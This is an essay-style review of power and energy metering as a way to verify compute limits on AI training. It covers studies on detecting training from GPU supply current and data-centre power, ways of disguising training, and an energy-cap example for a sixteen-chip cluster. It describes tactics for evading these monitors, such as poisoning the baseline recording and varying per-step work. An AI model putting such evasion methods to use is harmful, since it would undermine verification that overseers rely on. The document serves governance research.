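No published proposal appears to cap the energy of a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, five of which include power monitoring. They group power monitoring with the methods for finding hidden sites, and the thresholds they list are all in FLOP, FLOP/s or numbers of chips.

Some papers treat energy as an indicator of computation. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025) argues that energy is easy to measure and that governments could use their control over energy projects to influence AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that data centres' existing power meters can provide a coarse estimate of FLOP, but that power alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

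According to that April 2026 paper, there was no known published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Several experiments appeared that autumn. Most test whether training can be recognised at all from meter readings, not how many operations a run has used.

The best measurements come from single chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their program distinguished training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stands out because the chip briefly draws less power each time it updates the model's parameters.

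They then disguised the training in four ways. A program that had learned from three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when they adjusted only a small set of extra parameters and mixed these updates with ordinary use of the model. Detection then fell to between 48% and 88%, but adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised it to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

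Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a program on an H200. The program learned the pattern of the owner's permitted work, rather than the pattern of training, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

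The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the monitor no longer detected one form of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording.

The evidence for a whole data centre comes from simulations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that relies on chips in a large run alternating between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Developers could try to hide a run by varying the amount of work in each step, but the method still detected at least 87% of runs over a day when they used the most effective version of this tactic. In small experiments,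 the variation also increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of roughly two to four. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, which is faster than some existing equipment. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) demonstrated AI clusters that adjust their demand to help the electricity grid. Its rack meters reported every 20 seconds or every minute, which was often enough to help a cooperative operator keep the cluster to a set power level but too slow to show a one-second rhythm.

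In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work by its power draw would probably be difficult if a government was trying to cheat, though easier with temporary access to its code. The later experiments are encouraging, but the chip measurements all come from one model of accelerator, and a government could disguise its work to fool the particular detector being used. Barnett describes a simpler last resort for governments that don't trust the monitoring, which is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that no power reaches them. This would be convincing, but nobody could use the chips.

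### A meter on sixteen chips

For small clusters, an energy meter would be most useful as evidence that no large run took place. Sixteen H100s at full power use 196 MWh a year, almost exactly the energy they need to reach 10^24 FLOP at full FP8 speed. A cluster that is often idle and averages a quarter of its full power would take four years to use that much. Until then, the owner could show an inspector the meter reading instead of code or data, which would protect privacy better than re-running the work.

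The inspector would have to set the limit somewhat below 197 MWh, in case the owner slowed the chips to save energy. Newer chips would need lower limits. The meter would have to be on the cables that feed the servers, because a building's main meter also counts the energy used by lifts, lights and kitchens. An owner could bypass this meter by plugging a server in elsewhere, so someone would have to seal the equipment and check it from time to time.

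As with a licence for chip-hours, an owner who runs a chatbot day and night would use up the energy allowance within about a year. The inspector would then need records of the work, or a current probe on each chip, to rule out an illegal run. If an owner never registered the chips, the inspector would have no meter to read.
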